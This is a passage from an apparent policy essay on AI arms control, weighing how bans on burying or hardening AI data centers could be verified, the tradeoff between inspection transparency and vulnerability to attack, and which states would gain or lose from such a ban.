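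Limits on fortification are hard to verify without helping an attacker. To check that a buried hall uses less than 100 megawatts, an inspector has to find every power line and cooling pipe that enters it. An attacker who could not reach the chips would want the same information, just as American planners wanted the location of Fordow's ventilation shafts. If an agreement bans burial, the owner has to reveal where its chips are and give up the rock that might have protected them.

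Inspectors may also see things unrelated to AI. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, because inspecting a data center could expose the military site. American offers of federal land to developers conflict with this advice. To inspect a cluster at Savannah River, for example, Chinese inspectors would have to enter a nuclear weapons site.

Several techniques could reduce how much an owner has to reveal. Inspectors could live at the site and have little contact with their own governments. They could also read the code once, record the power use and network traffic of permitted work, and later check only that the readings still matched. AI inspectors that report only compliance or violation would reveal even less, if both sides trusted them. None of these techniques hides the building's location or its connections to the surface.

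*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because of the tradeoff between transparency and security, but that an agreement limited to superintelligence has better prospects. It argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating, and governments that shared this view might accept more exposure than they would for an ordinary weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly predicted that states would resist costly verification while AI security was a low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing.

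Hardening can make transparency safer. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the superpowers exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They could take this risk partly because silos were hard to destroy even when their locations were known, and submarines at sea stayed hidden. Similarly, the owner of a cluster that could survive an attack would risk less by admitting inspectors than the owner of an unprotected one.

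Rival states could let each other bury their AI facilities in exchange for inspections. The inspecting state would learn much more about the project, which could prevent an attack based on a mistake. But it would also give up most of its ability to stop the project if the inspectors found something dangerous, so defenders of MAIM would object. The exchange would be much more attractive if the inspecting state could also veto the use of the chips. Until the technology for such a veto exists, the exchange suits states that fear misjudging each other more than being unable to act.

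### Who would gain and lose from a ban on fortification

A ban on hardening would most benefit a state that is behind in AI but has good saboteurs or long-range missiles, because its threats would remain effective. It would also suit people in any country who fear loss of control more than foreign domination, if exposure to attack did make developers more cautious. Developers would save the expense of digging, and each would have less reason to fear that a competitor was about to move out of reach of attack.

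The leading state would lose most from a bargain to leave AI projects open to attack. The United States would keep its largest clusters within reach of Chinese weapons and in exchange could threaten Chinese clusters, which is worth little while China is behind. The bargain would look better to American officials if the race became close or if they came to fear a Chinese accident. A trailing state with poor intelligence services and few missiles would also lose, since it would have to leave its own project exposed without being able to credibly threaten anyone else's.

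A ban that covered only burial would favor large countries. The United States, China and Russia could spread their clusters over a continent, but Singapore could not. The ban would also favor developers with unusually efficient algorithms, who could train strong models in halls small enough to stay below the limit.

A ban on hardening between only two powers would do nothing to protect data centers in the United Arab Emirates from Iran. If the United States pressed the Emirates to keep its clusters above ground to reassure China, it would be asking an ally to accept a danger that had already materialized. Exemptions could solve part of this problem. Interceptors that stop slow drones would do little against Chinese ballistic missiles, so negotiators could allow them almost anywhere without weakening the ban. They could also safely exempt small vaults for model weights and emergency services,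 as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was training frontier models inside them.
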